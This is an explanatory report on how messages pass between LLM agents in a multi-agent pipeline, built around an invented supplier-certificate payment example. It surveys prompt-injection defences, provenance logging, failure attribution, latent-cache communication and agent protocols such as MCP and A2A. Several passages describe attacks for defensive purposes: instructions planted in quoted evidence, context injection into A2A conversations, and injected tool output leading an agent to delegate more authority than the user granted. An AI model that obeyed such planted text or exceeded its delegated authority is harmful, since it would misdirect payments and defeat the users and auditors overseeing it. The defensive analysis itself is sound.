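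A lighter option is to check every tool call against fixed rules. Progent, one such system, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. But most of these results come from attacks that researchers wrote before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues note that twelve defences based on training or filtering had looked strong on such tests, but attackers who adapted to them beat most of them more than 90% of the time. When they tested Progent with the small model Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they tried only one hand-written attack template.

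### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that the sender's software calculates from a message and a secret key. The receiver can check the code without knowing the key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature proves that someone with the sender's key signed exactly this message. Checking signatures would expose the alterations in He and colleagues' experiment, provided the attacker did not have the sender's key and the receiver refused unsigned messages.

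A signature doesn't prove that the message is true or that the sender understood what it read. If the supplier's website misleads the research agent, the agent's software will still sign the resulting message. A compromised sender can also sign false messages. A signature doesn't show that a message is new either, so an attacker could resend last year's approval unless the signed text includes the payment number and the date.

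Paul and Nandy's results fit this only in part. When they added signatures and a record of each message's origin, the success rate of injection through tool outputs stayed at 43%, as one would expect if the senders were honest but deceived. The rate for injection between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%, which is harder to explain. In one of the four attacks in that category, an agent writes so much that the receiver loses track of its instructions. This attack worked 28% of the time without signatures, and signatures don't limit a message's length. If it had kept working at that rate, the average for the category would have been at least 7%, even if the other three attacks had stopped working entirely. Most of the attack messages may have entered the system without passing through a sender's signing software, in which case we can infer little about deceived senders from the drop.

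Their other measurements also call for caution. Combining schema checks, an instruction filter and a length limit cut injection through tool outputs to 9.5%, but left injection between agents at 31%, although the same checks applied to those messages. The paper doesn't explain the difference. All the defences together cut the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2% and added about a quarter of a second to a run of 4.8 seconds. The filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content.

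A signature is most useful in the payment pipeline if it comes from the certifying body. The supplier can alter the date on a scan, but it can't produce the certifying body's signature for the new date. The payment agent's software could also require that signature before lifting the hold.

### Quoted evidence that contains an instruction

The gate between the research agent and the analyst needs the exact line that states the expiry date. The supplier wrote or scanned that line and could add an instruction to it. A search would still confirm that the quotation matches the page, because the instruction is on the page too. Quotation marks also give little protection, because the receiving model still reads the words inside them.

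The payment agent doesn't need the quotation. Software can compare the line with the page, extract the date and pass on four values, each from a fixed set: the certificate's status, the expiry date, the file number and the page number. With four possible files of up to 64 pages each, the message carries about 22 bits. The full line can stay in storage for employees to read.

The letter of 16 March is harder, because someone has to judge what it means. A model without tools could read it and return "granted", "applied for", "refused" or "unclear". An instruction in the letter might still cause the model to return "granted", so that answer should lead to a check with the certifying body and should never be enough to release money.

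Closed values also leave out anything the designer didn't foresee. If the list had contained only "renewed" and "not renewed", the analyst would never have seen the word "application". The analyst can't make payments, so the company can let it read the quoted lines, as long as the analyst can send the payment agent only closed values.

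## What a later investigator can reconstruct

If the payment agent receives only closed values, the supplier can't send it an instruction, but the message also explains very little. Suppose the company does pay on 4 May 2026, and in September an auditor asks why it paid a supplier without a valid certificate. The message to the payment agent contains the status "valid" and no sign that anyone mistook an application for a renewal. The auditor has four questions, and each needs different material:

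| Question | What helps most | What can stay unclear |
|---|---|---|
| What did each agent send? | The exact message, with its sender, receiver and time | Whether the message was true |
| What was it based on? | Evidence, such as a file, a page, a quoted line and a hash | Whether the sender ignored other material |
| Which agent introduced the error? | Each agent's conclusion and the input it worked from | Why the agent went wrong |
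| Can someone run the step again? | Saved inputs, model version, settings and the state of the tools | Whether the rerun matches the original |

A rationale or reasoning trace helps most in explaining why an agent went wrong, if it accurately reflects the agent's reasoning. A single confidence score adds little, but a series of scores can show at which handoff a doubt was lost. No ordinary message contains everything needed to rerun a step.

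### Provenance as a graph

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general model for recording where things come from. It has entities (such as documents), activities (such as reading a document) and agents, which in PROV are the people, organisations or software responsible. Links between them show which entities an activity used and generated, and which entities derive from earlier ones.

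Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, adapt this model to language-model agents. Their main additions are links for "supports" and "contradicts", which compare what two items say. PROV has no equivalent, because it records how something came about and not whether the result was justified. For the certificate error, the graph would contain these links:

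| Link | How the auditor can establish it |
|---|---|
| The research agent's reading step used the certificate and the letter of 16 March | Software log |
| That step generated the message "valid" | Software log |
| "Valid" derives from the claim that the supplier renewed, which derives from the letter | The agent's own account, or a reader's judgement |
| The letter does not support the claim | A reader's judgement |
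| The expiry date on the certificate contradicts "valid on 4 May" | Comparison of two dates |
| The analyst's step used "valid" and generated "yes" | Software log |
| The payment step used "yes" and generated the payment | Software log |

Working back from the payment, the auditor finds that the error began with a claim that was derived from a letter but is not supported by it. A graph with only PROV's links would lead the auditor to the same letter but would not show that anything was wrong.

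The right-hand column matters because some links are more reliable than others. Wang and colleagues regard an agent's own account as the weakest kind, since an agent can cite a passage it never used. Even with a perfect log, an investigator can establish that the analyst received "valid", but not that the analyst would have answered differently without it.

Logs also need protection against later changes. The survey found no mention of signing or other tamper protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems it reviewed, so an outside auditor has to trust whoever holds the log. A common remedy is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one. Anyone who edits an old entry then has to change every later hash, and an outsider who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the edit.

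### A short message and a fuller record

An investigator can have access to more than the receiving agent reads. The research agent can send the payment agent four values, each from a fixed set, while the surrounding software stores everything else, including the research agent's full input, the quoted lines, the tool results and any reasoning trace the provider makes available. An auditor can then read the supplier's words even though the payment agent never does.

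Capturing a full record of a run takes little engineering. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed a small program between the agents and their models that recorded every request, response and tool result without any change to the agents. They collected 220 failed runs and had an AI investigator look for the cause of each. It identified the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30% when it had the full record, compared with 54% and 17% when it had only the agents' outputs. Removing the inputs alone cut accuracy on steps to 19%, so a log of sent messages leaves out much of what an investigator needs. In a separate check of 184 failures from an older benchmark, the researchers judged that at least 21% couldn't be reliably explained from outputs.

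A full record takes a lot of storage if the software saves every request whole, because an agent usually resends its entire history to the model at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the saved requests total about 5 million tokens, compared with 100,000 if the software stores each piece once and uses pointers to it.

The privacy risk is harder to reduce. The record gathers in one place all the private details the company deliberately kept out of the messages. The company can store personal details separately so that it can delete them and keep the rest. It should also prevent working agents from reading the record, or the record becomes another channel between them. An AI investigator has to read the record and will come across any instruction the supplier planted there, so the investigator should have no power to act. Developers also need to avoid basing training rewards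 on the stored traces.

### Finding the agent responsible

Failure attribution is the search for the agent responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When, built from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human experts looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. This took three of them a total of 84 hours. Language models of the time identified the responsible agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the step where the mistake occurred in at most 14.2%.

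Current models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. On logs averaging nine steps, it found the right agent in 66.7% of cases and the right step in 50.8%. On logs averaging 29 steps, the figures were 82.1% and 35.7%. These results aren't directly comparable with the 2025 figures, which averaged over tests that did and didn't supply the correct final answer. The percentages for the longer logs are also consistent with a test set of only 28 cases, in which one case would change the score by 3.6 percentage points.

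A model's internal activations may contain information about a failure that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of the small model Qwen 7B, and it identified the step where the mistake occurred in 47.6% of the shorter logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt given to the same model. But the classifier had learned from labelled failures, so some of its advantage may come from patterns in the benchmark, such as where mistakes usually occur.

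*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) presents the most relevant method for message design, which examines handoffs one at a time. It describes a run in which a program correctly returned the towns Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. A record of where the information came from would link the wrong answer to a correct source, so BLADE also checks whether the receiver used its source faithfully and whether it introduced, passed on or repaired an error. In tests on four sets of failures, adding links between steps had mixed effects on accuracy, and then adding the checks on use raised it by 2.4 to 3.4 points. Across five sets, BLADE's accuracy averaged 66.8% in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 57.6% in identifying the step. Analysing all 1,228 runs cost about $1.90.

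These averages overstate how well the method would work on a company's own failures, which occur naturally, because three of the five sets come from Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers created each of that benchmark's 12,326 failures by inserting one error into a successful run. The cause is therefore certain, but it may also be easier to spot. On runs of the same multi-agent system, Magentic-One, BLADE found the exact step for 80.9% of inserted errors and 31.0% of natural ones. Run length probably explains part of the gap, since accuracy on inserted errors fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps.

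Investigators also have to agree on what responsibility means. Under the definition in Who&When, the research agent is responsible for the certificate error, because correcting its misreading would have stopped the payment. Chen and colleagues instead hold a later checker responsible if catching such mistakes was explicitly its job. Under their definition, the analyst would be responsible, even with the same log, if the company had given it the quoted lines and told it to check them. The record should therefore include a written description of each agent's duties.

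### Recording every agent's answer

Tracing an error to an agent is much easier when every agent chooses from a fixed set of answers and someone later learns the right one. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested pipelines in which a planner, an executor and a critic each answered the same multiple-choice question. Software compared the recorded answers with the correct one and traced each final error to an agent. The auditor could do the same for the certificate once the certifying body confirmed that no renewal was in force on 4 May. The research agent's "valid" is the first wrong entry, and no later agent corrected it.

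Barrak also compared these recorded, structured handoffs with plain ones, using eight combinations of models on three benchmarks. Accuracy was higher with the structured handoffs in 17 of the 24 comparisons, lower in five and the same in two. The largest gain was 36.2 points, for three Claude Sonnet 4 agents answering programming questions. The largest loss was 2.3 points.

The handoffs probably don't explain the largest gains in accuracy. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4 got 46% of the programming questions wrong. As the planner in the recorded pipelines, it got 3.9% wrong before any handoff, when it had seen only the question. A different prompt or answer format is a more likely cause. On logic questions, where Claude did about equally well alone and as the planner, the recorded pipelines changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +3.8 points.

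Later agents repaired a wrong answer in 1.3% to 10.0% of cases and damaged a right one in 0.25% to 1.9%, depending on the model and role. The repair rates look low partly because they seem to be percentages of all questions, including those whose answers were already right. The highest rate matches 79 repairs in 789 questions, which would be about half of the wrong answers that reached that agent. Barrak reports that the recorded pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model, but most of the extra cost presumably comes from running three agents instead of one.

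Often nobody knows the right answer yet, and the company has to decide which of a thousand finished runs to examine. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate from a completed log how likely each agent is to be wrong. Their model starts from signs in the receiver's own output. It then reads the exchange with the sender and calculates two adjustments, one for the case that the sender was right and one for the case that it was wrong, and weights them by the sender's estimated risk r:

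receiver's log-odds of error = own log-odds + (1 − r) × adjustment if right + r × adjustment if wrong

Suppose the receiver's own log-odds are −1 (a 27% risk) and the adjustments are −0.5 and +2. If r is 0.3, the log-odds rise to −0.75 (a 32% risk). The same calculation then applies to the next agent in the chain.

Including the exchanges raised the AUROC for the final agent by about 0.05 on average over reading the receiver's text alone. In pipelines, carrying the risk along the chain raised the AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655. That is still closer to guessing (0.5) than to a reliable ranking, and the tests used small Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters. Such a score could help an auditor choose which runs to examine first, but it is a statistical association and can't establish blame.

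### Running the step again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that an investigator can't tell from reading a finished log what caused a failure and what merely accompanied it. To test a cause, the investigator has to restore the situation before the suspected step, change one thing and let the agent continue.

For the certificate, the auditor could run the research agent 20 times with its original files and 20 times with the letter removed. If it answers "valid" in 18 of the runs with the letter and one of the runs without it, the letter is very likely the cause. The payment tool must be a dummy, or the test could pay the supplier again.

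Restoring a saved state may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued each with a fixed program instead of a language model. The saved copies were identical by hash, but the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies with one another would not have exposed the problem, because they all agreed. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. The differences never changed the final result in this test, but they could matter when a model reacts to a failed tool.

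A company that rents its models has less control, because the provider may update or retire the version that made the mistake. Reruns have also helped only modestly so far. In tests by Chen and colleagues, adding them raised accuracy on steps from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### Agents that exchange internal states

All of this applies to agents that send text. Some experimental systems instead pass on a model's internal numbers, which Shi and colleagues proposed as a way to preserve uncertainty. As a model reads, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache so that it needn't process the token again. *Beyond tokens* (2026) explains that a receiver with the sender's cache can continue as if it had read the sender's context itself.

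Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, remove text from the reasoning as well:

1. The sender reads its input and builds up a cache.
2. It doesn't write out its reasoning. It feeds the numbers from its final layer back in as the next input, up to 80 times.
3. Software places the sender's whole cache in front of the receiver's, layer by layer.
4. Each later agent does the same, and only the last one writes text.

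The researchers report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than with single models or text messages, 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens, and runs 4 to 4.3 times as fast. Their method requires all agents to run on the same model. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) translates caches between different models and also reports better results than text. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) uses a much smaller translator and reports that, in early tests, communication was 8.5 times as fast as text, with higher accuracy.

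The gains in accuracy don't prove that the cache carries useful thoughts. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave receivers the cache from a different question. In the main tests, on standard benchmarks that the receiver could solve alone, this changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points, the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using the wrong question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Much of the benefit on those questions came from having a well-formed cache, even one from a different question.

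The result was very different when only the sender knew the necessary facts. Receivers built on Qwen3 8B answered essentially every question correctly when given the right cache, but scored 23% to 25%, about the same as guessing among four options, when the cache lacked the facts. In the certificate pipeline, too, only the sender has the facts, since only the research agent opens the files. The channel would therefore work there, but it would also pass on the misreading.

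The auditor would then lose most of the answers to the four questions. Software can store what the research agent sent, but nobody can read it. The agents in the middle write no conclusions, so the auditor cannot look for the first wrong entry. Storage also grows, reaching about 279 MB of cache per example in the tests in *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026). If the company keeps the caches and the model, the auditor can still run the step again and could also swap caches as Cheng and colleagues did.

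Sending a short readable note beside the cache doesn't solve this, because the note doesn't show what the receiver took from the cache. Brito and Baquero bind the note to the cache with a signed list of their hashes. In their recorded tests, this method detected all 295 altered caches and accepted all 774 unaltered ones. But a signature doesn't show that the research agent read the letter correctly. Readable text can also carry meaning between models that isn't stated in its words, so it isn't fully transparent either.

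### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A pipeline that checks suppliers' certificates probably isn't high-risk under the Act. Even if it were, the six-month minimum would require the company to keep the logs for a payment on 4 May only until 4 November. The Act doesn't specify whether a log must include the messages between agents or their reasoning.

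OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is the closest thing to a common technical format. It describes a run as a trace of timed operations called spans, such as one call to a model. Wang and colleagues treat it as a foundation, but it has no links to show whether evidence supports a claim. In 2025 the project still labelled its conventions for AI agents as in development, so field names could change. The conventions also advised software not to record the text of prompts and answers unless the user switched this on. With that default, the auditor could see when the research agent called its model and how many tokens it used, but not the word "valid".

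## What existing agent protocols carry

OpenTelemetry covers how software records a message after an agent sends it. The protocol, the shared rules two programs follow when they exchange messages, partly determines what a message can hold. It gives some kinds of content a fixed place where the receiver's software can look for them, and leaves the rest to free text or private agreement.

### "Inform" and "request" in the 1990s

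Researchers funded by the US defence research agency DARPA developed an early language for agents, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), at the start of the 1990s. A KQML message wraps its content in an outer layer that lists the sender, the receiver, the content's language and the message type, such as "tell" or "ask-if". In 1997 a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), published a rival, FIPA-ACL, whose final version has 22 message types. An agent uses "inform" to pass on a fact, "request" to ask the receiver to do something, and "request-when" to ask it to act once a condition becomes true. The analyst agent could have used "request-when" to ask for payment once the certifying body grants the renewal.

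FIPA defined these message types by the sender's state of mind. A sender may "inform" only if it believes the statement and doesn't think the receiver already has a view on it. It may "request" an action only if it believes the receiver is the one to carry it out and doesn't think the receiver already intends to.

In 1998, two computer scientists objected to defining messages by the sender's beliefs. Munindar Singh argued in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* that an observer sees only messages, and so can't tell whether a sender believes what it tells others. Michael Wooldridge argued in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that a standard needs some way to test whether a program complies with it, and nobody had a general method for determining a program's beliefs from its code. Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. An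 agent that sends "inform" would commit itself to the truth of the statement, and others could hold it to that.

The objection applies equally to confidence fields. A score of 0.8 is a claim about the sender's inner state, which the receiver can't check from one message. Singh's proposal suggests a better definition, in which a score commits the sender to being calibrated. The receiver's owner could then test that commitment against past cases. A protocol that adds a confidence field without such a definition standardises how the score is written without specifying what it means.

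FIPA's rules wouldn't have caught the certificate error, because the research agent believes the application is a renewal, so its "inform" complies with them. The type label also constrains language models less than it did older agents, which parsed the content as a formal language. A command inside an "inform" had no effect on those agents, but a language model may follow it.

### What MCP and A2A specify

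Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools, but a developer can also put a whole agent behind an MCP tool, in which case the tool's result is the handoff. Under the November 2025 revision of the specification, a result must contain a list of content blocks, such as text, images or links to files. It may also contain structured data, and if the tool has declared a schema for that data, the server must follow it. For example, a certificate-checking tool could declare a status field with four permitted words, and the client could reject anything else. Each content block can also carry a priority from 0 to 1, which indicates how important the block is, not how confident the agent is in its content.

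Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 for handoffs between agents that different companies may run. Its developers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare, in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*. Suppose the company in the example hires an outside firm whose agent checks certificates. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a handoff could go like this:

1. The company's agent fetches the firm's agent card, a file that lists the other agent's skills, its address and how to log in.
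2. It logs in and sends a message made up of parts. Each part holds exactly one of four things: text, a file, a link to a file, or structured data.
3. The firm's agent opens a task, which has an identifier and a status such as "working", "completed" or "input required".
4. It returns its result as an artifact, which is also made up of parts.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* requires a message to have an identifier, a role and parts, and an artifact to have an identifier and parts. The role is "user" for the agent that asks and "agent" for the one that answers. No required field covers the grounds for an answer, so an artifact whose only part is the word "valid" meets the requirements.

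Messages, artifacts and tasks can carry metadata, an open list of named values. An extension gives some of those values an agreed meaning. An agent's card lists the extensions it supports, and the client's request lists the ones it wants to use. The specification gives an invented example of a citation extension, which attaches a title, authors, a link, an access date and the relevant text to an artifact. These fields are close to the evidence a gate needs, but they don't include a page number or hash.

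Adding a field without an extension is risky, because the specification advises software to ignore fields it doesn't recognise. A research agent could send "confidence: 0.6" and the receiver's software could silently drop it. An agent should also carry on without an extension it doesn't support, unless an agent's card marks the extension as required. If the payment agent's card required an extension for stop conditions, the agent would have to return an error to any client that didn't declare support. The analyst's software would then have to at least claim to understand stop conditions to send a payment request.

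A2A supports schemas more loosely than MCP does. In one of the specification's examples, a client asks for a list of support tickets and puts the schema it wants in the metadata. The reply is a text part that happens to contain a correctly structured list. A company that wants to limit a field to a fixed set of values has to write its own software to check them.

Cards can carry a digital signature. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the open-source agent infrastructure project AGNTCY, explains that a client can use the signature to confirm that a card came from the domain it claims. The signature covers only the card, not later messages. It would help the company confirm that it had reached the right firm's agent, but it wouldn't prove later that this agent had sent "valid".

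### Agents that keep their workings private

One of A2A's guiding principles is "opaque execution", meaning that agents work together based on what they declare and exchange, and don't have to share their thoughts, plans or tools. This lets competitors connect their agents without exposing how they built them, and lets a client use an agent whose model provider doesn't release reasoning traces.

The principle allows an agent to include a rationale in any text part, but it means the client can't demand one under the protocol. The client can't demand the action log either, so the company couldn't check whether the outside firm's agent had contacted the certifying body.

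A2A's record of the exchange may also have gaps. The agent that does the work decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and a client that loses its connection may miss status updates. Under the specification, messages "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". A designer should therefore put a stop condition in an artifact, where results belong, rather than in a status message that the payment agent might never receive.

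### ACP, ANP and Agora

IBM launched the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025, and its developers merged it into A2A that August. Unlike A2A's core, ACP had optional metadata for citations and for the steps of an agent's reasoning and tool use. The abbreviation still causes confusion because it also refers to the Agent Client Protocol, an active protocol that connects code editors to coding agents.

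The other two protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), let agents negotiate their own formats. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Agora uses protocol documents, written descriptions of a message format that agents can share, adopt and change. Two agents could write one for certificate checks, and other agents could reuse it. Agora's design assumes that agents cooperate and doesn't define what an attacker might do. ANP adds an identity layer, in which each agent has a decentralised identifier, a name it can prove is its own without relying on a central registry. Above that layer, agents negotiate which format to use.

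ANP is the least mature protocol compared in *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), which describes it as a white-paper protocol with vague rules for closing a session. Agora began as a research project. Neither ANP nor Agora has industry backing comparable to MCP's or A2A's.

### Which contents have a standard place

In the table, "required" and "optional" mean that the protocol defines a field or mechanism for that purpose. "Extension" means that two parties can agree to add one, including by negotiating a format. The MCP column describes a tool's result.

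| Content | FIPA-ACL | MCP | A2A 1.0 | ACP | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Optional | Required | Optional | Required | Extension | Extension |
| Confidence | Extension | Extension | Extension | Extension | Extension | Extension |
| Evidence | Extension | Extension | Extension | Optional | Extension | Extension |
| Reasoning | Extension | Extension | Extension | Optional | Extension | Extension |
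| Stop condition | Optional, in part | Optional, in part | Optional, in part | Optional, in part | Extension | Extension |
| Requesting person's identity | Extension | Extension | Extension | Extension | Extension | Extension |
| Signature | Extension | Extension | Optional, on the agent card | Extension | Optional, to prove the agent's identity | Extension |

All six formats allow extensions, so each could carry every item in the table. In practice, an extension is useful only if both sides know it. MCP and A2A can both carry a file or a link, but neither has a field to mark it as support for a particular claim, so the evidence row lists them as needing an extension.

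A2A and MCP only partly support stop conditions. An A2A task can pause with the status "input required" or "authorization required", and MCP lets a server ask the user a question before it continues. In both cases, the agent doing the work pauses, and neither mechanism lets the analyst forbid the payment agent to pay. There are also no separate fields for the unmet prerequisite, the responsible authority or the permitted fallback. An agent can explain these in the message attached to the status, but only as free text.

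### What Eon had to add

Eon, a cloud data company, ran into two of these gaps. Its engineers built an assistant called Buzz that answers staff questions from a company's cloud inventory, customer records, support desk and call transcripts. About twenty specialist agents run inside one service, but three had to move outside it, including agents that customers might build themselves. Eon connected those three through A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, published in August 2026, is the team's account of the results.

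The first gap was that A2A has no field for the person asking a question. It handles identity in the login that accompanies a request, so if Buzz forwards a question under its own login, the other agent can identify only Buzz. This matters at Eon because the definition of an "active customer" can differ by team and region, so the right answer depends on who is asking. Eon's engineers worked around the missing field by writing the user's name into the context identifier, which is meant for grouping related messages. The receiving agent extracts the name from the identifier and reads the data catalogue with that user's access token, so the user's permissions limit what it can read.

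The team warns that this works because Eon controls both ends. Under version 1.0, clients should not invent context identifiers unless they know how the server will process them. Eon still uses version 0.3 and would like the standard to have a proper place for the asker's identity.

Provenance was the larger gap. Buzz might report that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, but a colleague can't check that number without knowing, for instance, which tables it came from and what counted as a success. The engineers wrote an extension that attaches an envelope called DataContext to the answer, and this envelope counts as evidence for the purposes of the certificate. The extension mechanism is the same in versions 0.3 and 1.0, so the extension should still work after an upgrade. But an agent from another company won't produce the envelope unless its developers adopt Eon's extension too.

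Despite these gaps, Eon would choose A2A again, mainly because of the agent card. When a customer adds an agent, Buzz reads its card and can start sending the agent questions without any new code from Eon. The account covers only one team's experience, and the foundation that published it also hosts A2A, but it is specific about what the protocol lacks.

### Three security analyses

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, searched A2A's specification for attacks that would work even if everyone followed it perfectly and turned on every optional protection. They had language models turn the text into 929 formal statements, then use these to map the protocol's 37 states and the 76 transitions between them. Models then looked for sequences of permitted steps that would break one of the protocol's security goals. An automated check rejected one of the 17 candidate flaws. The researchers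 reviewed the other 16 by hand and found 11 genuine flaws, four false alarms and one duplicate.

The reported precision of 73.3% is the 11 genuine flaws divided by the 15 distinct candidates that reached manual review. The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of all real flaws that a method finds. Together, these figures imply a recall of 100%, but no one had an independent list of A2A's flaws to compare against, so the method may have missed some.

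Three of the flaws matter most for handoffs:

- **Context injection.** A context identifier has no owner. Any logged-in client that knows another client's identifier can start a task in that conversation, receive answers based on its history, and plant text that affects later answers.
- **Identity loss.** Each agent knows only the agent that called it directly. If the last agent in a chain asks for authorisation, the request travels back to the user with no indication of which agent made it or why.
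- **Unverified skills.** An agent's card can list skills that the agent doesn't have. A signature on the card proves who published it and not whether the list is true.

The first flaw makes Eon's workaround look riskier to copy. An identifier built from the user's name is easier to guess than a random one. If a receiver trusted the name without also requiring the user's token, any client could pose as that user. Other flaws include the lack of a time limit on paused tasks, which would let a payment be delayed indefinitely if a pause went unanswered.

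The researchers confirmed the three flaws with computer-checked models. In each, the attack succeeded against A2A's existing protections and failed once they added their proposed fix. They didn't try the attacks on deployed systems, where developers may already have added their own checks. They reported context injection and identity loss to A2A's maintainers. The project's Technical Steering Committee is working with them on changes to the specification, but the paper doesn't describe the committee's position.

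Whether all of these are flaws in the protocol depends on what a protocol should settle. A2A's specification deliberately leaves authorisation rules to each implementation. Lotfi and colleagues decided in advance not to treat vague delegation to implementers as an intentional exclusion, so they could still count a missing rule as a flaw. A maintainer could reply that a competent developer would check who owns a conversation. The researchers' case is more persuasive for identity, because a chain of agents can preserve the user's identity only if every agent follows the same rule.

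Zheng and Zhang's classification of protocol violations can separate these cases. In March 2026 they tested five protocols against 11 security principles of their own, using a program that searches a formal model for rule-breaking sequences. They found 33 violations among the 55 combinations of protocol and principle, then ran 42 tests based on such sequences against the protocols' official software. They sorted the violations into four categories, depending on whether the specification requires the property, recommends it, doesn't mention it, or leaves a whole layer of the protocol underspecified. The total of 33 therefore includes violations of existing rules and of rules that the researchers think should exist.

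Sorted by where the decision lies, some of the main findings look like this:

| Finding | What the specification provides | Where the problem lies |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's official software library doesn't clean tool outputs | Servers must do so | Implementation |
| A2A agents may publish unsigned cards | Signing is optional | Implementer's choice |
| A2A clients can join another client's conversation | No rule on ownership | Specification |
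| A2A agents can pass on more authority than they received | No limit on delegation | Specification, or a deliberate omission |

The first entry is debatable, because MCP's specification assigns the duty to whoever runs a server, and a general-purpose library can't know which text is dangerous in a particular application.

In their most distinctive result, Zheng and Zhang modelled five ways of connecting protocols through shared software and found 20 violations. In the main example, an injected instruction enters through an MCP tool and leads an agent to delegate more over A2A than the user authorised. Analysing either protocol alone would not reveal this problem. Some of their findings were still being disclosed confidentially to the developers when the paper appeared.

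In February 2026, Anbiaee and colleagues, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, compared MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP. They identified 12 risks and rated each protocol on their likelihood and impact when developers set up, run and update it. These ratings are judgements, and Lotfi and colleagues point out that they rest more on earlier literature than on the specifications. The comparison also includes an experiment on MCP, which doesn't require software to verify which provider a tool belongs to. The researchers connected several servers at once and measured how often an agent's request ran a tool from the wrong one. In the certificate example, an agent could query the certifying body's register and get a validly formatted answer from the supplier's server instead.

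### Should a standard include more?

A2A's designers favour a small core. In *A2A Extensions* (2025), Stephens, Bu and colleagues at Google argue that one format may not suit every case, and that extensions let developers add what their domain needs. A successful extension can later become part of the core. Small cores are also easier to adopt, and A2A's core is only now becoming stable. Ghumare warns that almost all the details about individual fields in guides from 2025 are now wrong. FIPA's history gives some support to the case for a small core, since its much richer standard never spread far beyond research, though there may be other reasons for that.

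The argument for a larger core is that some fields are useful only if everyone has them. Eon can require provenance from its own agents but not from agents run by strangers. Lotfi and colleagues want a signed record of the original user and the chain of delegation, either in the core or in a standard extension. Trent (2026) writes in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* that the unsettled question is whose access token a request carries when it reaches the final system.

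The two sides are easier to reconcile field by field. The case for standardising identity is strong because software can verify a signature or an access token, and if one agent drops the user's identity, every later agent in the chain loses it too. A citation field is also a good candidate, since ACP already had one and software can check the cited file, page and quoted line. Confidence is a poor candidate until someone defines what a score commits the sender to. A required reasoning field would conflict with A2A's opacity and could encourage developers to train models to write traces for an audience.

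Adoption figures give little guidance on how urgent this is. Zheng and Zhang report more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software libraries, but automated builds can download the same library many times. A2A launched with over 50 partner companies, and the Linux Foundation, which took over the project in June 2025, counted more than 150 supporting organisations within its first year. But an organisation can support A2A without using it, and Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reported in November that only five of 22 AI firms used it.

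Public agent cards are no better a measure. In *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, Lane (2026) found that most of the companies examined so far published only a generic, single-skill card served by their documentation host. The marketplace OpenSea was an exception. In a companion article, *Splunk Put An A2A Card On Its Agent Observability Docs* (2026), Lane reports that Splunk published a card for its documentation, while its competitors Datadog and New Relic went straight to MCP.

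The slow uptake is consistent with the Australian government's August 2026 study, in which Reid and colleagues found few deliberate connections between agents. A company whose agents all run in one system can also use any format it likes. This gives standards bodies some time, but the customers who do connect agents across companies most need to know who asked for what.

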